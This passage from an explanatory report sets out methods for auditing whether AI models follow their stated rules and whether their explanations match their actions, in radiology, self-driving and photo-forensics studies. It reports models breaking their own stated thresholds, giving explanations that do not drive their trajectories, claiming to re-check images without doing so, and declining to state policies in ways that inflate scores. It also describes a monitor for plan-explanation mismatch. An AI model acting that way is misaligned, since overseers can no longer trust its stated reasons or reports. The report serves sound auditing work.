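The best score, o4-mini's 0.80, excludes the 13 of 45 categories (29%) for which the model gave no testable policy, usually because it declined to describe one. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 0.57, about level with GPT-4.1's 0.55. Even 0.57 may be too high, because a second judge model found no testable policy in another 13 of o4-mini's answers. Auditors should always report, alongside the violation rate, the share of rules that a model couldn't or wouldn't state. Otherwise a model could improve its score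 by describing only the rules it can easily follow.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the questions, which demanded precise criteria. Mittal acknowledges that this may push models to state more absolute rules than they otherwise would. Category names can also mislead. DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed that it always refuses requests involving "religious proselytizing", then wrote a cheerful post promoting Hinduism when a user asked for one. The label may have sounded more sinister than the request. To avoid this, an auditor can describe typical cases in a sentence or two before asking for the rule.

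A general promise is even less informative about a model's behavior than a stated policy. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open text models the role of a workplace assistant and asked how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Each model then made a decision in one of 12 regulated fields, and the researchers pushed back against it. A separate model rated the strength of the promise from 1 to 5 and checked the decisions.

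The promise scored at least 4 in all 5,760 runs, but in the study's standard condition the models broke the policy after the pushback in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. The promises were mostly true, but no one could have used them to find the exceptions or choose between the models. Gemma complied 3.3 percentage points more often than GLM under identical instructions, and an operator who compared only their promises would have expected no difference. A constant stated confidence is useless for the same reason. Kang and colleagues note that a question about the specific policy might have separated the models better, but they didn't test one.

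Making a model reason before it acts does not reliably bring its actions in line with what it says. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) compared the values that four models endorsed with the values in the advice they gave. Having the models write out their reasoning first reduced agreement in three of them and increased it slightly in the fourth.

### A procedure for finding rule violations

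Suppose a hospital's system states that it reports a heart as enlarged when the *cardiothoracic ratio* is 0.50 or more. This ratio is the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest width of the chest. The system and its results are invented, but the threshold is a standard one. The auditor could test the rule in seven steps:

1. Ask for the rule without an image, in several fresh sessions and with different wordings. Ask for the quantity, the threshold and any exceptions.
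2. Ask again with various X-rays attached. If the threshold moves from one X-ray to another, record that the system has no stable rule.
3. Collect X-rays whose ratio radiologists have measured. Include many that are well above or well below 0.50, since a violation there can't be a close call.
4. In a fresh session for each X-ray, ask only for the verdict, using the prompt and format that clinicians will use.
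5. In another fresh session, ask only for the ratio. Repeat this a few times, and set aside X-rays for which the answers fall on both sides of 0.50.
6. Compare the verdict with the model's own ratio, and the model's ratio with the radiologists'.
7. Ask for the verdict once more with the radiologists' ratio in the prompt. A verdict that contradicts the rule now can't be due to bad measurement.

The first step's question about exceptions matters because the accepted threshold depends on how the technician took the X-ray. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.50 when the beam passes from back to front and 0.55 when it passes from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. If a system correctly uses both thresholds but mentions only the first, an auditor would record a violation on every front-to-back X-ray with a ratio between 0.50 and 0.55, even though the only fault is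 that the system's statement is incomplete.

Suppose the auditor has 200 usable X-rays. The comparisons in the sixth step sort them into four groups, illustrated here by a heart with a true ratio of 0.44:

| Model's own ratio | Model's verdict | Diagnosis | X-rays in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Normal | Measures correctly and follows its rule | 130 |
| 0.53 | Enlarged | Measurement error | 30 |
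| 0.45 | Enlarged | Rule violation | 24 |
| 0.53 | Normal | Measurement error and rule violation that cancel out | 16 |

The model broke its rule on 24 + 16 = 40 X-rays, or 20%, and measured 30 + 16 = 46 wrongly, or 23%. An auditor who only compared verdicts with the radiologists' ratios would count 30 + 24 = 54 failures. That count includes 30 X-rays on which the model measured wrongly but followed its rule, and it misses the 16 on which the model contradicted its own measurement and reached the right verdict by luck. The colour experiment's violation rates have the same weakness, because they compare each answer with the true coverage instead of the model's own estimate.

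The two faults need different repairs. A model that measures badly needs a measuring tool, but if it measures well and then doesn't apply the rule to the result, ordinary software should make the comparison, because it will check whether a number is at least 0.50 the same way every time.

Steps 4 and 5 use separate sessions because a model that gives the ratio and the verdict together can adjust one to fit the other. However, the model may estimate a different ratio in each session, as Claude Opus did with the apple, so some apparent violations may only be changes in its estimate. The last step checks for this by giving the model the correct ratio. If violations then nearly disappear, unstable measurement was probably the main cause.

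The auditor needs more X-rays if the hospital has to rule out rarer violations. Even a model that never breaks the rule may be deciding on some other basis that happens to agree with it, so its stated reasons need a separate test.

### Evidence from chest X-rays

No published study has run this whole procedure, but *CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) came close. It tested ten models on 1,200 cases covering 12 chest X-ray tasks, including heart size. After giving its verdict, a model had to pick the criterion it had used, identify the relevant structures on marked images, work out the measurement or describe the finding, and give a final decision. The test for that case ended at the model's first mistake.

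The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed all the stages in about 17% of cases, after an adjustment for the number of attempts. Models often chose the right criterion and then failed to find the structures it applies to. For tasks with a measurement, the researchers also asked the model for a value with its final decision and checked whether that value fell in the range the model had picked one stage earlier. On the same adjusted scale, the value fell in that range 68% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lee and colleagues infer that models often approximate a result from the look of the X-ray instead of calculating it. Agreement generally improved when the researchers supplied coordinates and explained the calculation.

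These models are old, and current ones would probably have a higher completion rate. The rate also can't serve as a violation rate, because it doesn't separate ignorance of the criterion from failure to find the heart or errors in arithmetic. The mismatched values are more relevant, because they suggest that an auditor shouldn't assume a model based its verdict on the measurement it reports.

Measuring tools can greatly improve accuracy. In the tests by Ranjit and colleagues, a small general-purpose VLM judged heart size by eye, with the organs outlined for it. It detected 87% of enlarged hearts but recognised only 21% of normal ones as normal. When it could call software that measured the heart and chest and compared their ratio with the threshold, those figures rose to 96% and 93%. It is unclear from the poor result without tools whether the model measured badly or ignored the threshold.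 The procedure above would help determine which.

Some of that improvement may come from how the researchers established the correct answers. With tools, the model scored 100% on two of the other four conditions, which is suspiciously high and would be easier to achieve if the reference answers came from similar measurements. The gain was smaller in a check against CT scans. Among 122 patients with confirmed enlargement, mainly of the aorta, the model detected it in 84% without tools and 94% with them. The group included no healthy patients, so this check doesn't measure how many false alarms the tools prevent.

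The model still made errors when it used the tools. When it had to infer the direction of the X-ray beam, the main source of error was getting the direction wrong and so applying the wrong threshold. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to how the model handled numbers, not to the tools. A hospital can avoid the first problem by taking the beam direction from the X-ray's record, and the second by having the software issue the verdict directly.

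A model can also pass a test of whether it follows its stated rule while missing every case of a disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five open models on questions about collapsed lungs. Two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" to all 864 questions, although half of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung. Their explanations listed the correct signs of a collapsed lung but described them as absent.

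Those explanations and verdicts agree perfectly, so an auditor who compared them only with each other would find no violations. To detect the failure, the auditor must compare the model's observations with the X-rays, as the sixth step requires. HuatuoGPT-Vision was not generally unable to answer "yes", since with the same forced prompt it detected 79% of lung nodules but 6% of collapsed lungs. A test on one finding therefore can't replace a test on another.

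### What the drawings can tell a hospital

The colour experiment isolates a fault that would be hard to isolate in clinical data. When a model misreads a difficult X-ray, the cause could be poor vision, missing medical knowledge or a disregarded rule. Colour drawings require no special knowledge, and the researchers know the exact coverage. When GPT-5 mini estimates that coverage well but still contradicts its own threshold, the most likely cause is a failure to apply the rule. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model will follow a clear rule just because it can make the necessary measurement.

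A violation rate for heart size, or for anything else in medicine, can't be estimated from the drawings. "Red" has no official definition, and a speaker may reasonably call an apple red for reasons unrelated to the area covered. The cardiothoracic ratio has an accepted definition and threshold that appear many times in models' training text. Models could therefore follow it more closely than a colour threshold they have just made up, but the familiarity could also make no difference, since having memorised a criterion did not help models apply it in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

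The experiment also cannot predict how a current frontier model would behave. Claude Opus 4.6 already followed its thresholds much more closely than the other four models, and newer models may do better still. But even within this group, the more capable model did not always do better. On plain shapes, GPT-5 was no closer to its thresholds than its smaller version.

The influence of familiar objects is the finding most worth testing in a clinic. A note in the scan request could sway the model's verdict on a heart by suggesting a likely answer, as the word "apple" may do for a patch of red. Nobody has shown this, but the experiment is simple. The auditor sends the same X-ray twice, once with a request that mentions long-standing heart failure and once with a request for a routine check on a healthy adult, and asks for the ratio and the verdict in separate sessions as before. If the ratio is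 0.45 both times but the verdict changes from "normal" to "enlarged" when the request mentions heart failure, the request has overridden the rule.

The same design works for driving. A carmaker can keep the gap to the vehicle in front at one second and change only the type of vehicle or road. If the system applies the two-second rule it states, it should flag every version.

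## Testing whether stated reasons match what the system does

A car can follow its stated two-second rule and still display a false reason for a particular manoeuvre. In the earlier junction example, the display read "Slowing for the red light" while the car was slowing for the vehicle in front. To catch this error, an auditor has to find out what the car would have done with a different explanation, and in a different scene.

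### How an explanation can come apart from the motion

A driving *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and the car's recent motion. It puts out a text that explains the next manoeuvre and a *trajectory*, a list of points the car should reach over the next few seconds. Four designs described by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, show how loosely the two can be connected:

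- In OmniDrive, the part that plans the trajectory doesn't receive the explanation at all.
- In ORION, the planner receives a list of numbers from the language model instead of the words it wrote.
- In Alpamayo, the language model writes one sentence, and a separate planner draws on that model's internal activity.
- AutoVLA writes its explanation first and then generates the trajectory in the same stream of tokens, so the words can influence the motion directly.

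Even in AutoVLA, the written reasoning doesn't have to determine the motion, because the model still has the images when it plans. It could learn to brake at red lights and to write "red light" without either skill depending on the other.

Standard training does little to make a system's stated reasons match what it does. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) point out in *Commit2Drive* that the usual training texts are never checked against the recorded driving, and that later training mainly rewards the trajectory. They found that in the MindDrive model, the stated speed decision contradicted the planned trajectory in 83.5% of video frames. For yielding (slowing down or stopping), the figure was 19.8%, so many of the contradictions probably concerned less dangerous choices, such as whether to hold speed or accelerate.

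### Editing the reasoning, then the scene

The test has two sides. On one side, the auditor keeps the images, replaces the explanation with one that calls for a different manoeuvre, and has the model plan from there. Any change in wording might disturb the trajectory a little, so the auditor also tries a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracts its effect:

effect of meaning = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

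Here "distance" is the average gap between corresponding points of two trajectories. The auditor also edits the images to remove the object cited in the explanation, then has the model generate a new explanation and trajectory.

For the car at the junction, the auditor would need four versions of the scene to separate the possible causes:

| Light | Slow vehicle in front | Only the light matters | Only the vehicle matters | Either is enough |
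|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Red | No | Brakes | Drives on | Brakes |
| Green | Yes | Drives on | Brakes | Brakes |
| Green | No | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

The original scene is the top row, where all three possibilities look the same.

### Four driving models

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four models, using 349 driving events for three of them and 799 scenes from another dataset for ORION. To compare the models, they also blanked each model's cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives the effect of each text edit as a percentage of that movement, calculated from the published averages. The last column shows how often the car went in the direction, left or right, that its unedited explanation named.

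| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision taken from another scene | Stated direction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 4% | 1% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's trajectory depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, changing the meaning of the explanation moved the trajectory, but deleting the explanation had no more effect than paraphrasing it. A false sentence can therefore send this car off course, even though removing its original explanation would barely change its course. An auditor who changed the text but never deleted it would wrongly conclude that the explanation normally steers the car.

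Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because changing the meaning of a decision had at most a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since a car without cameras could end up far off course, whereas switching from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move it only a metre or two. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory 2.1 metres more than paraphrases did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. The measure also covers only how far the trajectory moved, so it can't show whether the car carried out the new manoeuvre.

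The researchers also erased the cited object from the images, along with its shadows and reflections, in 104 to 164 cases for each of three models. The new explanations stopped mentioning the object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the trajectory didn't always change with the explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for an entering vehicle, but its trajectory stayed about the same. The paper gives examples of this failure but doesn't report how often it happens.

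AutoVLA usually went in the direction it stated, even though the content of its text had little influence on its driving. One likely reason is that it also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left can lead it both to write about turning left and to turn left.

### Questions about causes

A model might also explain its driving badly because it doesn't know what matters in the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by sorting the visible things in 850 street scenes into three groups. An *active* thing, such as a green light, affects what the car is doing now. A *dormant* one, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, would affect it after a single step. A *distractor*, such as a car parked on the shoulder, has no plausible influence. The benchmark includes 7,285 questions based on these labels and 1,000 reference trajectories for altered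 scenes, such as one where the light is red instead of green.

The study tested ten driving models and three general-purpose VLMs. The general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Four driving models scored below chance, perhaps partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Alpamayo-1.5, which is built on Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 33.7 points lower than that model but planned better, with an average error of 1.31 metres compared with 1.79. OpenREAD scored only 2.3 points below its own base model, so training for driving doesn't have to make a model's answers about causes much worse.

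Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions correlated only weakly (−0.1) with trajectory error. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether the text influences the motion within any one of them.

The altered scenes come closer to testing that. UniDrive-VLA, which had the smallest error on the real scenes (0.68 metres), missed the reference trajectories by 2.90 metres when the prompt described a change. However, the images still showed the original scene, and it may be sensible for a driving system to rely on its cameras over a text prompt.

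Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory versions in one scene, and its trajectory didn't change. The October study found a clear effect for the same model over 349 events, which should count for much more than one scene. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that tests on another benchmark, VLADriveBench, also showed that reasoning shapes Alpamayo-1.5's actions but not ORION's.

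### Checking each plan on the road

Nobody can edit the scene while the car is moving, but software can compare each explanation with the trajectory the system plans alongside it. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that does this for Alpamayo-1.5.

Comparing an explanation with the system's trajectory only makes sense if the explanation is sound. The researchers therefore judged 150 explanations from simulated drives on whether the claims about the scene were true, whether the manoeuvre was safe and whether the reason supported it. A third failed, mostly because they described things the images didn't support. Of the explanations involving keeping to a lane, 61 of 75 passed, compared with only 16 of 42 involving lane changes. Of the 100 sound explanations, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

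A monitor can't read such mismatches directly off the coordinates. "Nudge left" means left within the lane, while the trajectory gives positions relative to the direction the car was facing at the start. The monitor bridges this gap in four steps:

1. Take a detailed road map and list the routes the car could follow from its current position.
2. For each route, measure how far every planned point lies from the centre of the lane, and add up the squares of these distances. Keep the route with the smallest total.
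3. Describe the trajectory relative to that lane, including how its distance from the centre changes.
4. Give this description, the raw coordinates and the explanation to another AI model, the *judge*, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

In one case, the explanation was to nudge left around a trash bin. The car did move left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the explanation stated. The trajectory still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right.

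The table shows how four judges did with the coordinates alone and with the lane description added.

| Judge | Caught of 26 mismatches, coordinates only | Caught, with lane | False alarms in 74 matching pairs, coordinates only | False alarms, with lane | Typical time per check, with lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 21 | 15 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 21 | 16 | 7 | 3.75 s |
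| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 23 | 28 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 | 23 | 28 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The lane description helped mainly by preventing false alarms on curves. The same confusion probably affects the October study's left-or-right results for the Alpamayo models, since that study judged direction by where the trajectory ended. If it measured the endpoint from the car's initial heading, it would have counted the trash-bin case as a contradiction. Human annotators found a mismatch in 26% of the Alpamayo-1.5 explanations that were sound, so the 54% contradiction rate for direction is probably too high, although the two studies used different cases.

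The monitor isn't ready to control a car. Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan ten times a second, and the only judge fast enough to keep up raised the most false alarms. Even the lowest false-alarm rate, 4 in 74, would produce a false alarm about every two seconds if each plan's risk were independent. In practice, false alarms would cluster because successive plans are similar. When Yu and colleagues required two alarms in a row from the Qwen judge, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

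A mismatch is still a useful warning. Of the 26 mismatched trajectories, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. When the lane description was included, every judge flagged those 7. No consistency check can be expected to catch the other 2, because the car did what its explanation described and the plan was still dangerous.

When the monitor raises an alarm, logging the case or alerting the supervisor is safer than making the car follow its explanation. People selected the sound explanations by hand for this test, and the monitor cannot do this automatically. In cases where MindDrive's text and trajectory contradicted each other, Zhang and colleagues compared both with an expert's driving and found the text wrong in 71% of cases and the trajectory wrong in 13%.

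### Does training for agreement make driving safer?

Developers can also reward a model for acting in line with its explanations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links, including whether the scene description fits the images and whether the trajectory fits the stated reason, and used its verdicts as a reward. All five links held in 61.4% of cases after this training, compared with 43.4% after training on trajectory accuracy alone, but the average trajectory error was about 4% higher. Google's Gemini both labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio and scored the final results, so part of the gain may reflect quirks in Gemini's judgments.

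To test safety, the researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 street scenes. The explanation and the trajectory both responded properly in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the model trained on accuracy alone. Both rates are very low, and a difference of two scenes is too small to show an improvement. The researchers also did not test the planned trajectories by driving them, even in simulation.

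Zhang and colleagues tested their system, Commit2Drive, in a driving simulator. It has to state a decision as a type of manoeuvre and a target, such as slowing to a given speed. In training, each scene is paired with several permissible decisions, each with its own trajectory, so the system can't get the trajectory right from the scene alone. After training, the planned trajectory contradicted the stated decision in only 1.8% of frames. When the researchers forced a different decision, the trajectory followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive.

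The improvement in driving was much smaller. On a score that combines distance completed with penalties for traffic violations, Commit2Drive got 78.5. MindDrive got 73.2 when Zhang and colleagues ran it and 78.0 in its own published results. Removing the alternative trajectories from training raised the contradiction rate from 2% to 25% and lowered the driving score by 2.9 points, which is some evidence that agreement helps. But SimLingo scored 85.1 even though its plans contradicted its statements in 49.3% of frames. It learned from different data, so the comparison isn't fair, but its result shows that a high score doesn't require agreement.

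Agreement between the stated decision and the plan is also a weaker guide to what the car will do than a supervisor would assume. The motion Commit2Drive carried out differed from its stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the car keeps replacing its plan. A display that matches the current plan perfectly may be out of date a second later.

### "Let me check the image again"

Some explanations describe a check instead of a cause. Models that reason at length often write that they are looking at the image again, and a radiologist may take this as a second reading. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, devised a test called VisualSwap to find out whether such a sentence has any effect:

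1. Let the model reason about an image and reach an answer.
2. Replace the image with a similar one for which the right answer is different.
3. Keep the old reasoning, add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue.
4. Compare its accuracy with its accuracy when it sees only the new image.

They made 800 pairs of images, mostly diagrams, charts and other problems from mathematics and university subjects, and tested 15 open models. Accuracy fell for all of them, by as much as 60 percentage points for one version of ERNIE-4.5-VL. Models trained to reason at length usually did worse than the standard versions. In a further test, the request to look again came from the user, in a new message:

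| Model | New image only | After the swap, with the model's own announcement | After the swap, when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

When Shi and colleagues instead swapped the image at a point where the model had produced such a sentence itself, accuracy was about the same or lower, so the added sentence being unnatural probably doesn't explain the result. The cause seems to be that the model draws little on the image at that point. Doubling the weight that the smaller reasoning model gave to the image raised its accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, with no further training.

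Swapping the scan imitates a case where the model's first reading was badly wrong, which is when a second look matters most. The results show that a model saying it is checking the scan again is poor evidence that it has corrected such a reading. The figures aren't error rates for ordinary use, because real scans don't change while a model is reading them.

A clinician who wants a second look should therefore ask for one, preferably in a fresh session. The largest reasoning model's accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of its old reasoning, and did not fall when they kept none. Asking does not guarantee a second look, though. When Felizzi and colleagues told a model to reconsider a blank ECG, it replied that it had found a tracing.

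### Reasoning or deference in medical models

When a medical model changes its answer to match an edited explanation, it may be using the explanation or deferring to any text it receives. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Position, Not Provenance* (July 2026), which tested two models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They ran each model on 1,000 questions about radiology images and based their main results on the roughly half that had fixed answers, mostly yes or no. For each question, another model changed one clinical detail in the written reasoning, such as the presence of a mass, so that the text implied a different answer.

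Each model then received the same edited text in two ways. When the text appeared as "evidence" in the prompt, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer 33.3% of the time and MedGemma 55.9%. When it replaced the model's own reasoning, those figures rose to 73.5% and 61.6%. An auditor who used only the first method would have concluded that LLaVA-Med's reasoning usually has little effect on its answers.

Three controls help to identify deference:

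- **A paraphrase with no clinical change.** As evidence, it altered under 3% of answers, so new wording alone explains little.
- **Removing the instruction to rely only on the evidence.** MedGemma now changed 46.9% of its answers instead of 55.9%, so about a sixth of its changes came from obedience. LLaVA-Med showed no significant difference.
- **Naming a different source for the same text.** MedGemma followed a "senior radiologist" slightly more often than a "medical student" (46.1% against 42.5%). LLaVA-Med treated the two alike, but changed its answer only 18.4% of the time when the prompt called the text its own earlier finding.

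Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their reasoning in most cases, but their results more safely support a narrower claim, that changing the reasoning can change the answer. Given the image and no reasoning, LLaVA-Med gave the same answer as with its original reasoning about 90% of the time, and MedGemma did so 82% of the time. As with Alpamayo-1.5, the original text was seldom needed to produce the result, even though changing the text can alter it.

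The average also obscures a dangerous weakness in how the models handle left and right. When the model's own reasoning was edited to change whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med changed its answer as the edit implied in 86.0% of cases and MedGemma in 74.3%. When the edit swapped left and right, the figures were 17.2% and 47.4%, though these come from only 29 and 38 questions. A surgeon who reads "left" in the reasoning therefore can't assume that the answer takes the side into account.

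An answer can also follow from the stated reasoning and still be wrong, because the model may have made up the description it reasons from. LLaVA-Med had the higher score on this test but got only 57% of the yes-or-no questions right, and it ignored the image entirely when Lotfinia and colleagues swapped X-rays.

### Does the explanation have to be the cause?

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a model's decisions, from faithful reasoning. One could argue that operators need neither, because an explanation can help predict what a system will do without causing it. AutoVLA's stated direction matched its motion about nine times in ten, so a supervisor could use it to anticipate a turn even though the words barely influence the trajectory. Yu and colleagues' monitor also works without any assumption that the explanation caused the plan.

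The objection holds for predictions in familiar conditions, where an auditor can count how often the statement and the motion agree. But a statement that isn't the cause of the motion remains reliable only while whatever links the two stays in place. The message "Slowing for the red light" stopped being accurate when a red light appeared with no vehicle in front. Investigators who want to know why a car hit someone face the same problem, because they need to know what would have happened had the scene been different.

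The required test therefore depends on how the supervisor uses the explanation. If the supervisor only needs to know what the car is about to do, the software can skip the model's explanation and compute a message such as "Slowing to 20 km/h" from the trajectory, so that it always matches the current plan. If the display will also give a reason, the carmaker should first test that type of reason by editing scenes, changing the light and the vehicle separately and together.

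## Testing verdicts on photographic evidence

A lawyer who asks a model whether a photograph of a dented car is authentic usually has only that picture, and can't rerun the accident as a carmaker can rerun a scene. No database lists every genuine photograph, so the lawyer can't look the picture up like a court case cited by a chatbot. The lawyer can therefore judge the verdict only by the model's record on other photographs whose origin is known. Two studies from 2026 provide such records, one for the kinds of photographs people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, and one for portraits.

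### Ability and leaning

*Sensitivity* is the share of fakes that a model labels fake, and *specificity* is the share of authentic photographs that it labels authentic. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the proportions of fake and authentic photographs in the test set.

A model can raise its sensitivity simply by calling more photographs fake, at the cost of its specificity. Two measures from signal detection theory separate its ability from its leaning. The theory treats the model as if it gave each photograph a suspicion score and called it fake above some cut-off. The scores of the authentic photographs and those of the fakes form two overlapping bell curves. The measure *d'* (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and *c* is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them:

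d' = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 16% of authentic photographs has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. A model that catches 50% of fakes and wrongly flags 2.3% of authentic photographs also has a d' of 2, but its c is 1. The two models separate fakes from authentic photographs equally well, but the second is biased towards answering "authentic". A negative c means a bias towards "fake".

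### Photographs from everyday disputes

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 authentic photographs in ten categories, including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made a fake from each description, 1,200 in total. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images, half of them fake, and four models judged all 1,400 images. Both groups could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

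No model classified an authentic photograph as fake. Sensitivity ranged from 32% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL-235B to 58% for Gemini 3 Flash, and it varied widely between generators. The last column of the table is calculated from the models' average sensitivity.

| Generator | Fakes caught by the models, on average | Fakes caught by people | Chance that a photograph the models call authentic is fake, if 10% are fakes of this kind |
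|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 97.6% | 93.0% | 0.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 86.4% | 83.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 40.3% | 62.4% | 6.2% |
| Flux-2-Max | 19.8% | 51.0% | 8.2% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 14.8% | 52.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 5.9% | 48.5% | 9.5% |

People missed 35% of the fakes and rejected 36% of the authentic photographs. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% in the bottom row as indistinguishable from chance. This slightly understates the participants' ability, because they called fakes from this generator synthetic more often than they did authentic photographs. Their d' for these fakes works out at about 0.3, which is still very poor. They did worst on genuine receipts and lists, rejecting 51% of them, often because of creases and warping that real paper has.

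The study's overall accuracy figures, 64.8% for people and 41.9% for GPT-5.1, aren't comparable because fakes made up six-sevenths of the images the models judged but only half of the images people judged. With equal numbers of real and fake images, GPT-5.1 would score 66% and Gemini 3 Flash 79%, and all four models would do at least slightly better than people.

### What a verdict of "authentic" is worth

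An insurer wants to know how likely a photograph is to be fake once the model has called it authentic. That depends on how common fakes are among the photographs it receives:

chance of a fake = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) / [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 photographs and 100 of them are fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. An average model from the study would flag about 6 of the fakes and call the other 94 authentic, along with all 900 real photographs. Of the 994 photographs it calls authentic, 94 are fake, or 9.5%. Any given photograph had a 10% chance of being fake before the check, so a verdict of "authentic" gives the insurer almost no new information.

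A "fake" verdict seems much more informative, since the models never gave one to an authentic photograph, but it could still often be wrong. A model with no false alarms on 200 authentic photographs could have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 13 or 14 of the insurer's 900 authentic photographs while correctly flagging 6 fakes, so about 70% of its "fake" verdicts would be wrong. An insurer should treat a "fake" verdict as a reason to investigate a claim, not to reject it.

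### Asking several models

For fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, a lawyer who relied on a unanimous answer from four models would be only slightly safer than one who asked the best model alone. Gemini 3 Flash detected 14% of these fakes, Gemini 3 Pro 7%, GPT-5.1 1.5% and Qwen3-VL 1%. Even if no two models caught the same fake, together they would catch only 23.5%. In the insurer's example, a unanimous verdict of "authentic" would then leave a 7.8% chance of a fake, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

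The models also tend to miss the same fakes. Tan and colleagues report correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between the models in which images they got right. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, whereas four independent detectors with the same average sensitivity would all miss only 9.9%. This comparison overstates how alike the models are because it treats every fake as equally hard to detect. If the models were independent within each generator's fakes, all four would still miss about 29%. Most of the overlap therefore comes from generators whose fakes every model tends to miss, and adding a fifth model of the same kind won't fix this.

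People's results correlated much less with the models' (0.26 to 0.34), so combining the two has more promise. People were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of images, the models were right and most people wrong on 10.4%, and both groups were wrong on another 15.2%. But a claims handler who disagrees with a model can't tell from the disagreement which of them is right. Disagreement is a good reason to look for evidence outside the picture, but that evidence is still needed when they agree, because both can be wrong.

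Specialised detectors did no better here. Tan and colleagues tested three, and the best caught 9.2% of the fakes. All three date from 2020 to 2023, so the result may not apply to newer detectors.

### Confidence in the verdict

The four models' stated confidence averaged 6.4 to 6.8 out of 7. Only GPT-5.1 ever answered "unsure", on 9 of 1,400 images. All four were less accurate when their stated confidence was higher. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at a confidence of 5 and 29% of the time at 7. People's accuracy rose with confidence, from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7.

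The reversal is probably due largely to the mix of images. Every error the models made was a fake they called real. In a set where most images are fake, a model that is more confident when it answers "real" than when it answers "synthetic" will be wrong most often when it is most confident. If only 10% of the images were fake, GPT-5.1 would be right about 93% of the time, and its high confidence would look fairly well calibrated even though it would still miss two-thirds of the fakes. The mix also distorts the study's comparison of calibration errors, which were 0.20 for people and 0.32 to 0.54 for the models.

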